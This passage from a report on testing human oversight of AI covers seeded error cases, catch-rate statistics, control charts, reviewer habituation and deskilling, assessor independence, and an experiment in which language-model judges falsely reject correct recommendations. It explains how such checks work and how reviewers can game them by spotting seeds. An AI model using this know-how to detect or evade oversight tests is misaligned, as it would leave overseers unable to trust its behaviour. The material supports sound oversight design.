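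Finally, a decision on a seeded case must never take effect. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number, and blocked it from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. For AI review, the system could quietly withdraw the case after the reviewer submits a decision, before any letter is sent or money is transferred. It shouldn't announce that other cases are real. Airport screeners may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when told that a suspicious item wasn't a projection, and a reviewer might similarly lose confidence in a justified override.

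### Deception, gaming and workload

Planting cases means deceiving staff, who may resent it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, assumed that a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists, so they told their participants about the extra test images. But the scheme itself needn't be secret. The airport screeners knew about the projections. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case. An organisation can tell reviewers that it plants cases and how it uses the results, and withhold only which cases are planted. Reviewers may then work more carefully. If the planting is permanent, that improvement is part of their ordinary performance, but a single announced fortnight of it would make reviewers look better than they usually are.

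If a bad score has consequences, reviewers also have a reason to look for seeds instead of errors. They could learn the signs of a fake, warn colleagues about particular cases, or override anything doubtful. Including seeds with correct recommendations lowers the scores of reviewers who override too much. To counter the other two tactics, the organisation can retire seeds after a few uses and, before using new ones, ask some reviewers to pick them out of a mixed pile. If the reviewers do better than chance, the seeds need more work. Who holds the test material also matters, and the section on who should do the assessing covers this.

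The extra work is small for some jobs and prohibitive for others. At the airport's target rate of 2.9 percent, 345 projections correspond to about 12,000 bags in six months. A loan officer who reviews ten applications a day would need about 345 working days to see 100 seeds at the same rate. If each review takes half an hour, the seeds would also take 50 hours of the officer's time. For online meetings, the lender would have to hire actors to play the applicants, much as airports do for covert tests.

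An organisation should not expect the extra work to make reviewers more discerning, either. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labour in a laboratory search task. In one, two people checked every image. In the other, one person checked each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 percent. The extra images made people readier to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that people got better at telling images with targets from those without. The groups were small, and the participants were young volunteers, not radiologists. For slow, low-volume decisions such as business loans, putting old files into a test set and paying more attention to d′ than to the catch rate is probably more practical.

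## How many cases are needed, and how often to test

A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 70 percent. But a reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run would score 14 or more about 6 percent of the time, and one who catches 85 percent would score 14 or fewer about 7 percent of the time. Twenty errors are barely enough to tell these two reviewers apart. Testing with more errors takes time, and the reviewer's catch rate may change during that time.

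### How uncertain a small test is

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit a result reasonably well. The method behind it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. If a reviewer catches a share $p$ of $n$ wrong recommendations, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\qquad\text{with } z=1.96$$

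| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 350 of 500 | 70% | 66% to 74% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, also describes an "exact" method, which gives a slightly wider range of 46 to 88 percent for 14 out of 20.

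Only wrong recommendations count towards $n$ here. If half the recommendations in a 100-case test are wrong, the catch rate has the precision shown in the second row, not the third. The other 50 cases determine the precision of the false override rate.

Comparing two reviewers takes even more cases. If one catches 14 of 20 errors and another catches 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 70 and 60 percent, an organisation would need to test each reviewer on about 350 wrong recommendations.

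These figures also hold only if the cases are varied. Peh and colleagues point out that in tests of practical work, people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get, and that several questions about the same material should count as a single unit. Twenty seeds with the same kind of forged invoice mostly measure how well a loan officer spots that kind of forgery.

### When a reviewer has missed nothing

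A perfect score doesn't mean that a reviewer never misses an error. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all $n$ errors is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5 percent of the time is therefore

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. No misses in 300 errors still allows a miss rate of about 1 percent.

For small tests, the exact formula is better than the shortcut. Peh and colleagues use it to check that an AI working alone can't pass their test questions, but the arithmetic is the same for reviewers. If a reviewer catches all five errors in a test, that shows only that their miss rate is below 45 percent. If they catch all ten in a larger test, the limit falls to 26 percent, and with 50 it falls to 6 percent. A reviewer would have to catch 29 errors without a miss to show that they miss fewer than one in ten.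 In a test with 20 errors, a single miss raises the limit from 14 to 22 percent.

The rule is easy to misapply to ordinary work. Suppose an auditor rechecks 300 of a reviewer's decisions and finds that no errors got through. Errors then probably get through in fewer than 1 percent of all cases. But if the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the 300 cases contained only about 15 errors, and the reviewer could be missing up to 18 percent of the AI's errors.

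### Reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

An organisation that wants to rank its reviewers also needs to know the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to chance. For catch rates, this is roughly

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+p(1-p)/n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' true catch rates and $p$ is their average. If the average is 70 percent and the standard deviation is 7 percentage points, 100 errors per reviewer give a reliability of 0.0049/(0.0049 + 0.0021) = 0.7. If the reviewers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same test has a reliability of only 0.37. Each score is as precise as before, but there is less difference to detect.

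This is why reliability fell at the airport where Buser and colleagues studied projected threats, even though the measurement error fell too.

Once an organisation has measured reliability for one length of test, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts it for another. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{r_k(1-r)}{r(1-r_k)}$$

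If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71 times as many, or about 171 cases. Reaching 0.9 takes about 386 cases. With only 20 cases, reliability would be 0.32.

The formula assumes that the added cases are similar to the original ones, which was doubtful at the airport because every projection appeared on a different bag. Buser and colleagues therefore compared its predictions with the reliability they observed at different numbers of projections, and the two agreed closely. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 took an average of 481 projections per screener in half a year. In the last half-year it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw.

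### Decisions about one person and decisions about a team

Buser and colleagues want a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score affects an individual. Less reliable tests more often rank people in the wrong order. If true ability and measurement error both follow bell curves, a test with a reliability of 0.7 puts two randomly chosen reviewers in the wrong order about 18 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent at 0.8 and 10 percent at 0.9. An 18 percent chance of a mistake may be acceptable when choosing who gets an extra training session, but it is hard to defend when deciding who keeps their job. Even at 0.9, a manager should look for other evidence before making that decision.

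Decisions about a team, such as whether to change the review screen, can use the team's combined results without ranking its members. If five reviewers each see 20 seeded errors and together catch 70 of the 100, the interval for the team's catch rate is 60 to 78 percent. The total would also be 70 if four reviewers caught 16 each and the fifth caught only 6, so the average can hide a serious problem with one reviewer.

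### How long it takes to collect enough cases

The volume of work limits how often an organisation can test. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and 2 percent of them are seeds. That is one seed a day, or 100 in 100 working days, which is nearly five months. If half the seeds are wrong, the reviewer will have seen only 50 errors in that time. Collecting 100 errors takes 200 working days, and collecting the 386 needed for a reliability of 0.9 (if 100 give 0.7) would take more than three years, by which time few organisations will still be using the same version of the AI.

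There are several ways to get 100 test cases sooner:

| Method | Working days needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% seeds, one reviewer | 100 | One extra case a day |
| 5% seeds, one reviewer | 40 | 2.5 extra cases a day, errors more common than usual, and a larger supply of seeds |
| Offline test set | 2 | Two days of ordinary work, and a catch rate that is probably too high |
| Pooling ten reviewers at 2% seeds | 10 | No usable result for any one reviewer |

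Partial pooling is a compromise between judging each reviewer separately and judging only the team. It combines a person's own score with the team average, giving the personal score more weight as the cases accumulate. In its simplest form,

$$\text{estimate}=r\times\text{own score}+(1-r)\times\text{team average}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of that person's score. Suppose the team average is 70 percent and true rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, as before. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 errors has a raw score of 50 percent but an estimate of 64 percent, because a reliability of 0.32 gives the score little weight. If the reviewer went on to catch 50 of 100, the estimate would fall to 56 percent.

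This makes small samples less misleading but adds no information about the reviewer. It also makes an exceptionally poor reviewer look closer to average until enough cases show otherwise. A manager worried about one dangerous reviewer should give that person an offline test instead of waiting for more cases.

### Reviewers of AI-written code approve more over time

Spreading a test over five months makes sense only if reviewers stay much the same during that time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that they may not. Over seven months, the 400 reviewers in the study completed 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI coding agents in public software projects. In each review, they could approve the change, ask for corrections or only comment.

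People approved 27.9 percent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a growing backlog. Approvals rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and 28 percent of reviewers became less approving.

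Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspected the code less carefully as they got used to it. They point out that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. AI-proposed changes weren't getting shorter either. In a statistical model, approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than it tracked the calendar date.

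None of this rules out the simpler explanation that the AI's code improved. Better code would also lead to more approvals of AI-written changes but not of human-written ones, and to fewer comments because there would be less to correct. The model can't separate these explanations, since a person's experience and the date always increase together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents got better. Without reference answers, the data show that behaviour changed but not whether the reviews got worse.

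### Separating the effects of exposure

Experiments could answer this better than logs, but most aren't designed to. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with people changing as they used it. They propose measuring four effects at each point in time. Suppose that six months into a trial, four groups of reviewers make the following shares of decisions correctly:

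| Group | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Got the AI for the first time this month | 88% |
| Had the AI from the start | 83% |
| Had the AI until last month, now without it | 76% |

The immediate effect, the gain from getting the AI for the first time, is 8 points. The habituation effect, the difference between long-term and first-time users, is a loss of 5 points. The global effect is the sum of these, a gain of 3 points. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which would suggest that using the AI had weakened people's own judgement. An ordinary trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a modest benefit, but not that most of the initial gain had disappeared.

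To create such groups, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others would start or stop using it at different times. A common alternative is to show the AI's advice on randomly chosen cases, so that the same people decide cases with and without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this generally gives biased results when earlier exposure to the advice changes later decisions.

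The design needs at least ten people for five periods, even with only one person in each group, and far more for precise results. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. So far, the support for it comes from proofs and simulations, not a field trial. A large hospital network could introduce an AI in stages this way, but a lender with a dozen loan officers couldn't learn much from it.

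### Evidence on loss of skill

A reviewer whose skill declines will find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on screen during the examination.

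*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, published in 2025. It covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction, and the rate fell to 22.4 percent after it. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025).

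However, the patients before and after were different people, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. A change in the kinds of patients or a seasonal pattern could therefore explain some or all of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting share. Among experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 percent before AI to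 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If they are right, reviewers who use AI every day are more like the Polish doctors.

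The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. Its planners wanted to detect a change from 30 to 35 percent, which by the standard formula takes about 1,376 examinations in each phase. That matches their target only if the two experience groups, at 688 each, are combined. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

The results for individual doctors are even weaker. Pedersen and colleagues classed three of the seven less experienced doctors as having lost skill. One of them found polyps in 22 of 96 examinations (23 percent) at first and in 3 of 17 (18 percent) at the end. The confidence interval for 3 out of 17 is 6 to 41 percent, so this doctor may just as well have improved.

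Other studies suggest no loss of skill, or even a gain. In a three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, doctors' detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced, though they may have been improving anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. Overall, the evidence justifies checking reviewers' unaided skill from time to time, but not assuming that it is falling.

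### Scheduled tests and tests after a change

Regular tests can detect gradual changes that nobody would otherwise notice. A test is also needed straight after any event that makes earlier results out of date.

The clearest reason to retest reviewers is a new version of the AI. Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new form of the test, so they would recheck every question and keep some in both forms to link the old and new scores. An organisation that tests reviewers could run the new model on its old seeds, retire the errors the model no longer makes and add new ones. It should keep some old errors for comparison, provided reviewers haven't learned the answers. If reviewers do as well as before on the old errors but worse on the new ones, the AI's mistakes have probably become harder to spot. If they do worse on both, the reviewers have probably changed.

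A change in the mix of cases can be just as important. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps in 56 percent of patients having follow-up checks after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 percent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic that started seeing more of the second group would record a lower detection rate even if its doctors were as good as ever. A lender that starts lending to farms likewise needs to include farm loans in its test cases.

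New staff should take an offline test before they start, since seeded cases would take months to give a useful result. An unexplained shift in the override rate is also a reason to test, but someone must first decide how large a shift matters.

### Control charts and false alarms

A control chart helps with that decision. It plots a figure over time, with limits that a stable process would rarely cross, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Suppose a reviewer handles 250 cases a week and normally overrides 10 percent of them. The limits are

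$$0.10\pm3\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{250}}=0.10\pm0.057$$

or 4.3 to 15.7 percent. The organisation would investigate a week with 10 or fewer overrides, or with 40 or more. A daily chart of 50 cases would be much less useful, because its lower limit would be below zero and it could never signal a fall.

Even if nothing has changed, such a chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 points, according to Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*. With weekly points, that is about one false alarm every seven years for a single reviewer, or about one every nine weeks across 40 reviewers with a chart each. Thomas Bzik, a statistician writing for the standards body ASTM, warns against wasting resources on "statistical phantoms" when many charts run at once. One remedy he describes is to set wider limits on the individual charts and monitor the process as a whole.

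Wider limits make the chart slower to detect a change. If the reviewer's override rate falls from 10 to 7 percent, the weekly chart already takes about 30 weeks on average to signal it. Adding a rule that raises an alarm when two of three consecutive points are more than two standard deviations from the average in the same direction cuts the wait to about nine weeks. It also makes false alarms more common, at roughly one every 220 points.

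Yu and colleagues suggest another kind of alarm, which triggers a second inspection whenever one reviewer approves many changes in a row. The length of the streak has to suit the reviewer's normal approval rate. Someone who accepts 90 percent of recommendations accepts 30 in a row by chance about once every 226 cases, or nearly every week in this example. A streak of 60 would occur by chance about once every 5,600 cases.

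An alarm should lead to a test before anyone draws conclusions about the reviewer. Overrides may have fallen because the AI improved, the cases became easier or the reviewer stopped checking. A lack of alarms doesn't prove that a reviewer is doing good work either. Reviewers A and B, compared earlier, both overrode 10 percent of recommendations, so a reviewer whose performance gradually changed from A's to B's would not trigger an alarm.

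### Nobody knows the best interval

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) says it is still unclear how often organisations should re-evaluate human oversight, and whether they should test again after system updates or staff changes. The half-year periods in breast screening and airport security are established practice, but the research described here on those schemes didn't compare them with other intervals. The Polish study found a difference within three months, which is some reason to doubt that a yearly test is enough, but it is a single study with a weak design.

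An organisation can at least avoid testing more often than its data allow. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 60 percent, it needs about 350 seeded errors before the fall and 350 after. If ten reviewers each get one seeded case a day and half of those cases contain errors, the team sees 350 errors in 70 working days, so comparing its results every quarter is reasonable. A single reviewer would need 700 working days for each side of the comparison. If the organisation compared one reviewer's results yearly, it could reliably detect only falls of about 17 points or more.

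More frequent testing gives reviewers more seeded cases and feedback, which may also change how readily they override the AI. A trial could help establish whether the extra testing is worthwhile by randomly assigning teams to monthly, quarterly or yearly tests and comparing how many errors they miss in ordinary work.

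## Who should do the assessing

Whoever chooses the test cases can change a team's score a great deal without falsifying anything. Suppose a team of reviewers catches 90 percent of an AI's obvious errors and 40 percent of its subtle ones. If 80 of the 100 errors in a test are obvious, the team will catch 80 percent overall. If only 20 are obvious, it will catch 50 percent. Assessors also decide which answers count as correct and how to present the results. They therefore need to know the work well and to have little stake in the score, but the people who know the work best usually stand to gain from a particular result.

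### What each candidate knows and stands to gain

| Assessor | What they know | What they have to gain | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Why they decided as they did, and how much time they had | A good score, especially if it affects pay or promotion | Their own past decisions, and the answers once a test is over |
| Peers | The work and its usual shortcuts | Leniency when their own turn comes, or a better position in a ranking | Case files that don't show the first reviewer's decision |
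| Line manager | Workload, staffing and who is struggling | A good result for the team, and fewer delays | Team results |
| Internal audit team | The organisation's procedures and how its teams compare | Favour with senior managers who want a clean report | Logs, test cases, reference answers and individual scores |
| The AI's vendor | Where the AI tends to fail, and what changed in each version | Evidence that the AI works and that any failures are the reviewers' fault | The types of error that reviewers miss, without names |
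| Outside auditor | Testing methods and how other organisations perform | Repeat business from the client | Raw data, and the right to choose its own sample |
| Regulator | The law, complaints and results from many organisations | Evidence that its rules work | Summary results, and the power to demand the rest |

Reviewers can help explain why a decision went wrong, but they can't say how many errors they missed.

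The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", in which peers check each other. In the sequential version, a second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, two people decide without knowing each other's answers. The sequential version suits decisions that allow time for reflection, but the parallel version is better for measurement, because a colleague who has seen the first decision may go along with it.

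Line managers often know why reviewers do badly, but they may be part of the reason. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Such managers are unlikely to report that their staff override the algorithm too rarely.

The vendor knows the AI's weaknesses best but sees little of the workload and training its customers give reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of automation bias don't match the way EU law divides responsibility between suppliers and users of AI. If either side assesses reviewers alone, it can easily blame the other.

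Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in a non-binding guide that the vendor build a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The organisation using the system would run this mode during testing and training, and analyse how people respond. In one of the guide's examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

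When the vendor supplies the errors, the organisation gets some it might not have found itself, but the vendor has a reason to choose easy ones. The organisation should therefore add errors from its own complaints and appeals. AESIA would also keep the forced error mode out of live work, because a deliberate error there could cause a real one. Properly designed seeded cases avoid most of that risk, so the organisation can use them alongside the forced error mode.

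### External audits and institutionalised distrust

The EDPS recommended in 2025 that organisations submit their human oversight to regular external audits that cover the people as well as the technology. Auditors should examine how uncritically operators depend on the system's outputs and whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing those outputs. They should also check whether the screen gives operators enough information and time to intervene, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system.

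The recommendation covers the causes of poor oversight better than it covers how to measure it. Its example of dependence is VioGén's agreement rate, which doesn't measure missed errors. The EDPS itself calls for standard metrics of oversight performance. Until they exist, an organisation that commissions an audit could contractually require the auditor to report catch rates and false override rates. The contract should also guarantee access to the original data, which Eticas lacked when it audited VioGén.

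Coming from outside doesn't guarantee independence either. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that auditors who want repeat commissions may favour their clients' interests, especially when the clients are powerful technology companies. Laux's remedy comes from democratic theory. Institutionalised distrust means designing an institution on the assumption that the people in it may be incompetent or self-interested, which gives outsiders better grounds for trusting it. Laux proposes six principles:

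- **Justification:** an organisation should produce evidence, from experiments if necessary, that its human oversight works.
- **Periodic mandates (rotation):** auditors should change from time to time, so that they don't become too close to the organisations they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motives matter less.
- **Limited mandates:** no oversight body should be able to expand its powers unchecked, and bodies with similar expertise should check each other.
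- **Accountability:** people whom poor oversight harms should be able to appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** organisations should publish how their oversight works and how well overseers did in tests, in terms that laypeople can understand.

The principles can conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor who has only just learned how the system works, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Keeping the organisation's old tests and raw results would also help, because a new auditor could then repeat the previous one's analysis.

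EU law generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match. Laux argues that if the purpose is greater accuracy, the law should require a third, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. A panel that sets reference answers also needs a third member, since two people who disagree cannot settle the matter by voting.

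Laux's argument is theoretical and aimed mainly at public institutions. He expects all six principles to help with bad incentives but is less sure about competence, which rotation might reduce. The EDPS adds that institutionalised distrust may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. In the EU Policy Lab's study of hiring and lending, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A panel made up entirely of such people would share that bias, so at least one member should come from outside the organisation.

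### Checklists and tests of performance

An auditor can check whether an organisation has the right arrangements in place or test whether its reviewers catch errors. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, expect methods to fall between these extremes. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether overseers have had training, know about their tendency to trust AI too much, and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The test could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's recommendations.

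The main objection to checklists is that an organisation can pass one without having effective oversight. Reviewer B, who overrode right and wrong recommendations equally often, could satisfy every item above. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items on skills, working hours and much else. If the items are vague, an organisation can defend whatever it already does as the best possible.

Still, checklists are cheap, and they tell a small business what it has to do. Langer and colleagues worry that without clear standards, small firms may hesitate to use AI at all. A checklist can also reveal basic faults faster than a test. It can show, for example, that reviewers can't correct the AI because they have no working override button. And where decisions are rare, it could take years to collect enough cases for a useful test.

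Empirical tests have their own drawbacks. They require people who can design studies and interpret the results, and findings from one workplace may not apply in another. Some goals also lack an agreed right answer, such as fairness, which has several definitions that can't all hold at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, such as by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But that would miss an organisation full of reviewers like B, because their checklist results would be clear and wouldn't trigger a test. It seems better to put test results on the checklist. An auditor could ask for the team's catch rate and false override rate from the past year, with confidence intervals, instead of asking whether reviewers know about automation bias. A small firm would at least know what to produce, and training certificates alone wouldn't be enough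 to pass.

Standards bodies have begun to address testing. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, and also covers the independence and competence of people who manually check biometric identifications. According to the British edition, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to all types of organisations. AESIA's guide already combines self-assessment with testing, as it includes a questionnaire alongside its forced error mode.

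*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar whose participants proposed more detailed measures, covering the organisation, the overseers, the AI and the tools that support oversight. These include costs, overseers' knowledge and mental workload, and the AI's performance with and without oversight, which is the most direct test of whether review helps. The participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

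### AI systems as assessors

An AI system could assess reviewers cheaply and without any motive to protect colleagues. But a test with reference answers doesn't need an AI judge, because anyone can count the errors a reviewer caught. The AI would be most useful for ordinary cases without known answers, but its own mistakes are also hardest to find there.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports an experiment on how language models check another AI's work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task had several criteria, such as price, food and service, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. The models also saw customer reviews, which always included the one that revealed any failure.

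The researchers varied the procedural trace, their term for the recommendation's description of the steps behind it. One version had no trace, another had a four-step summary, and a third went through every criterion in detail. A fourth added an explicit claim to have double-checked one criterion, which was the criterion that wrong recommendations failed. The researchers also varied whether each customer review included the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable.

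These are the combined results when the customer reviews had no restaurant names:

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false or unnecessary assurance | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The traces made the models more likely to reject correct recommendations, not to accept errors, and sensitivity hardly changed. Across all conditions, each step up in detail raised the odds of such a rejection by about 44 percent. Two Anthropic models changed little, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58 percent of correct recommendations to 96 percent.

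Naming the restaurant in each customer review cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. Before that, the model's stated reason for about 60 percent of false rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. But even with the names, Qwen3-Next's false rejection rate rose from 25 to 65 percent as the trace became more detailed. Its confidence gave no useful warning of these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

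The experiment covers only 19 tasks in one domain, with errors that were visible in the evidence, so it doesn't show whether a trace could hide a subtler mistake. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, it shows that an organisation can't assume an AI assessor is reliable just because it catches errors.

Even a small false-alarm rate in an AI assessor can badly distort a reviewer's score. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 30 of those and no correct ones. The true catch rate is 60 percent. An AI assessor then rechecks everything the reviewer accepted. It finds all 20 missed errors but also wrongly rejects 19 (2 percent) of the 950 correct recommendations. It therefore counts 39 missed errors and reports a catch rate of 30/69, or 43 percent. With the 39 percent false-alarm rate in the first row of the table, it would report 7 percent.

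The value of showing the assessor a trace also depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. The researchers calculate that when half are wrong, the detailed trace is worth showing only if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5 percent were wrong, and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do about 285 times as much harm.

An assessor might also react to a human reviewer's notes as these models did to traces, and give a reviewer who documents every check a worse score than an equally good colleague who writes one line. The experiment didn't test this, but removing the notes before scoring would be sensible. Each document should name the person or company it concerns. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier research in which language models rated their own outputs more highly, so the assessor shouldn't be the same model as the AI under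 review.

An organisation should measure an AI assessor's catch rate and false-alarm rate on cases with known answers before using it, and again whenever the model changes. The assessor can then help choose which ordinary decisions a human panel rechecks, provided the panel also sees a random sample of the rest. The assessor's verdict alone shouldn't count towards anyone's individual score.

### Fairness to the people tested

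Before testing starts, the organisation should tell reviewers what it will record, who will see the records, how long it will keep them and what could follow from a poor score. Records of a reviewer's speed and confidence can reveal personal information, such as when they are tired or struggling. If an organisation collects confidence ratings for training and later uses them to choose whom to dismiss, reviewers will have good reason to stop answering honestly. Limiting how it uses the data therefore protects staff and helps keep the measurements accurate.

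Reviewers also need a way to challenge the answers. Suppose the panel labelled 20 recommendations in a test as wrong, but two of them were actually right. A reviewer who judged every case correctly would appear to miss two errors and get a catch rate of 90 percent. Once a test case is no longer in use, reviewers should be able to see the answer and the reasons for it, and appeal to somebody who didn't write the case. Laux's principle of accountability concerns the people affected by decisions, but a right of appeal makes sense for reviewers too. Successful appeals would also help the organisation find bad test cases.

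One low score shouldn't lead to discipline, because short tests are too unreliable. Even a reliable low score may have causes outside the reviewer's control. The EDPS warns against making operators scapegoats and recommends investigating the whole system after a failure. If someone misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching to recover supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because internal policies and targets put volume ahead of accuracy. Those employees might well have scored poorly on individual tests, but retraining them wouldn't have removed the targets.

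Comparing reviewers on the same cases helps separate these causes. If nine of ten reviewers miss the same seeded error, the screen, the training or the test case is probably at fault. If one reviewer repeatedly misses errors that the other nine catch under the same workload, the problem is more likely to be with that reviewer. Any report of a person's score should therefore include the team's results on the same cases and how busy the reviewer was at the time.

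An organisation shouldn't leave applicants or patients at risk in order to be fair to reviewers. If a reviewer seems to be missing serious errors, a colleague can check that reviewer's decisions until a longer test confirms or rules out the problem. The organisation can do this without treating it as a punishment.

### A workable division of the work

No single candidate should control the whole process. For a large organisation, a reasonable division would be:

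| Task | Who does it | Who stays out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test cases | Experienced reviewers from another team, using past complaints, appeals and the vendor's list of known errors | Anyone who will take the test |
| Settle the reference answers | A panel of three experts, including one from outside the organisation | The vendor and the reviewers' managers |
| Run the tests and guard the answers | The internal audit team, reporting to someone outside the reviewers' department | The reviewers' managers |
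| See individual scores | The reviewer, a trainer and the few auditors who run the tests | The vendor, and managers unless a longer test confirms a serious problem |
| See team results | Managers, the vendor and, where the law allows or requires it, the regulator | Nobody in the organisation |
| Check the checkers | An outside auditor, replaced every few years | The internal audit team |

The outside auditor should check the internal team's work directly as well as read its report. It can recalculate the scores from the raw data and draw its own random sample of accepted recommendations for experts to recheck. It can also re-examine the reference answers. If it checks a random 60 of them and finds no mistakes, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 5 percent of all the reference answers are wrong. To test the panel, the auditor can add cases with known outcomes to those the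 panel reviews, without telling the members which ones they are.

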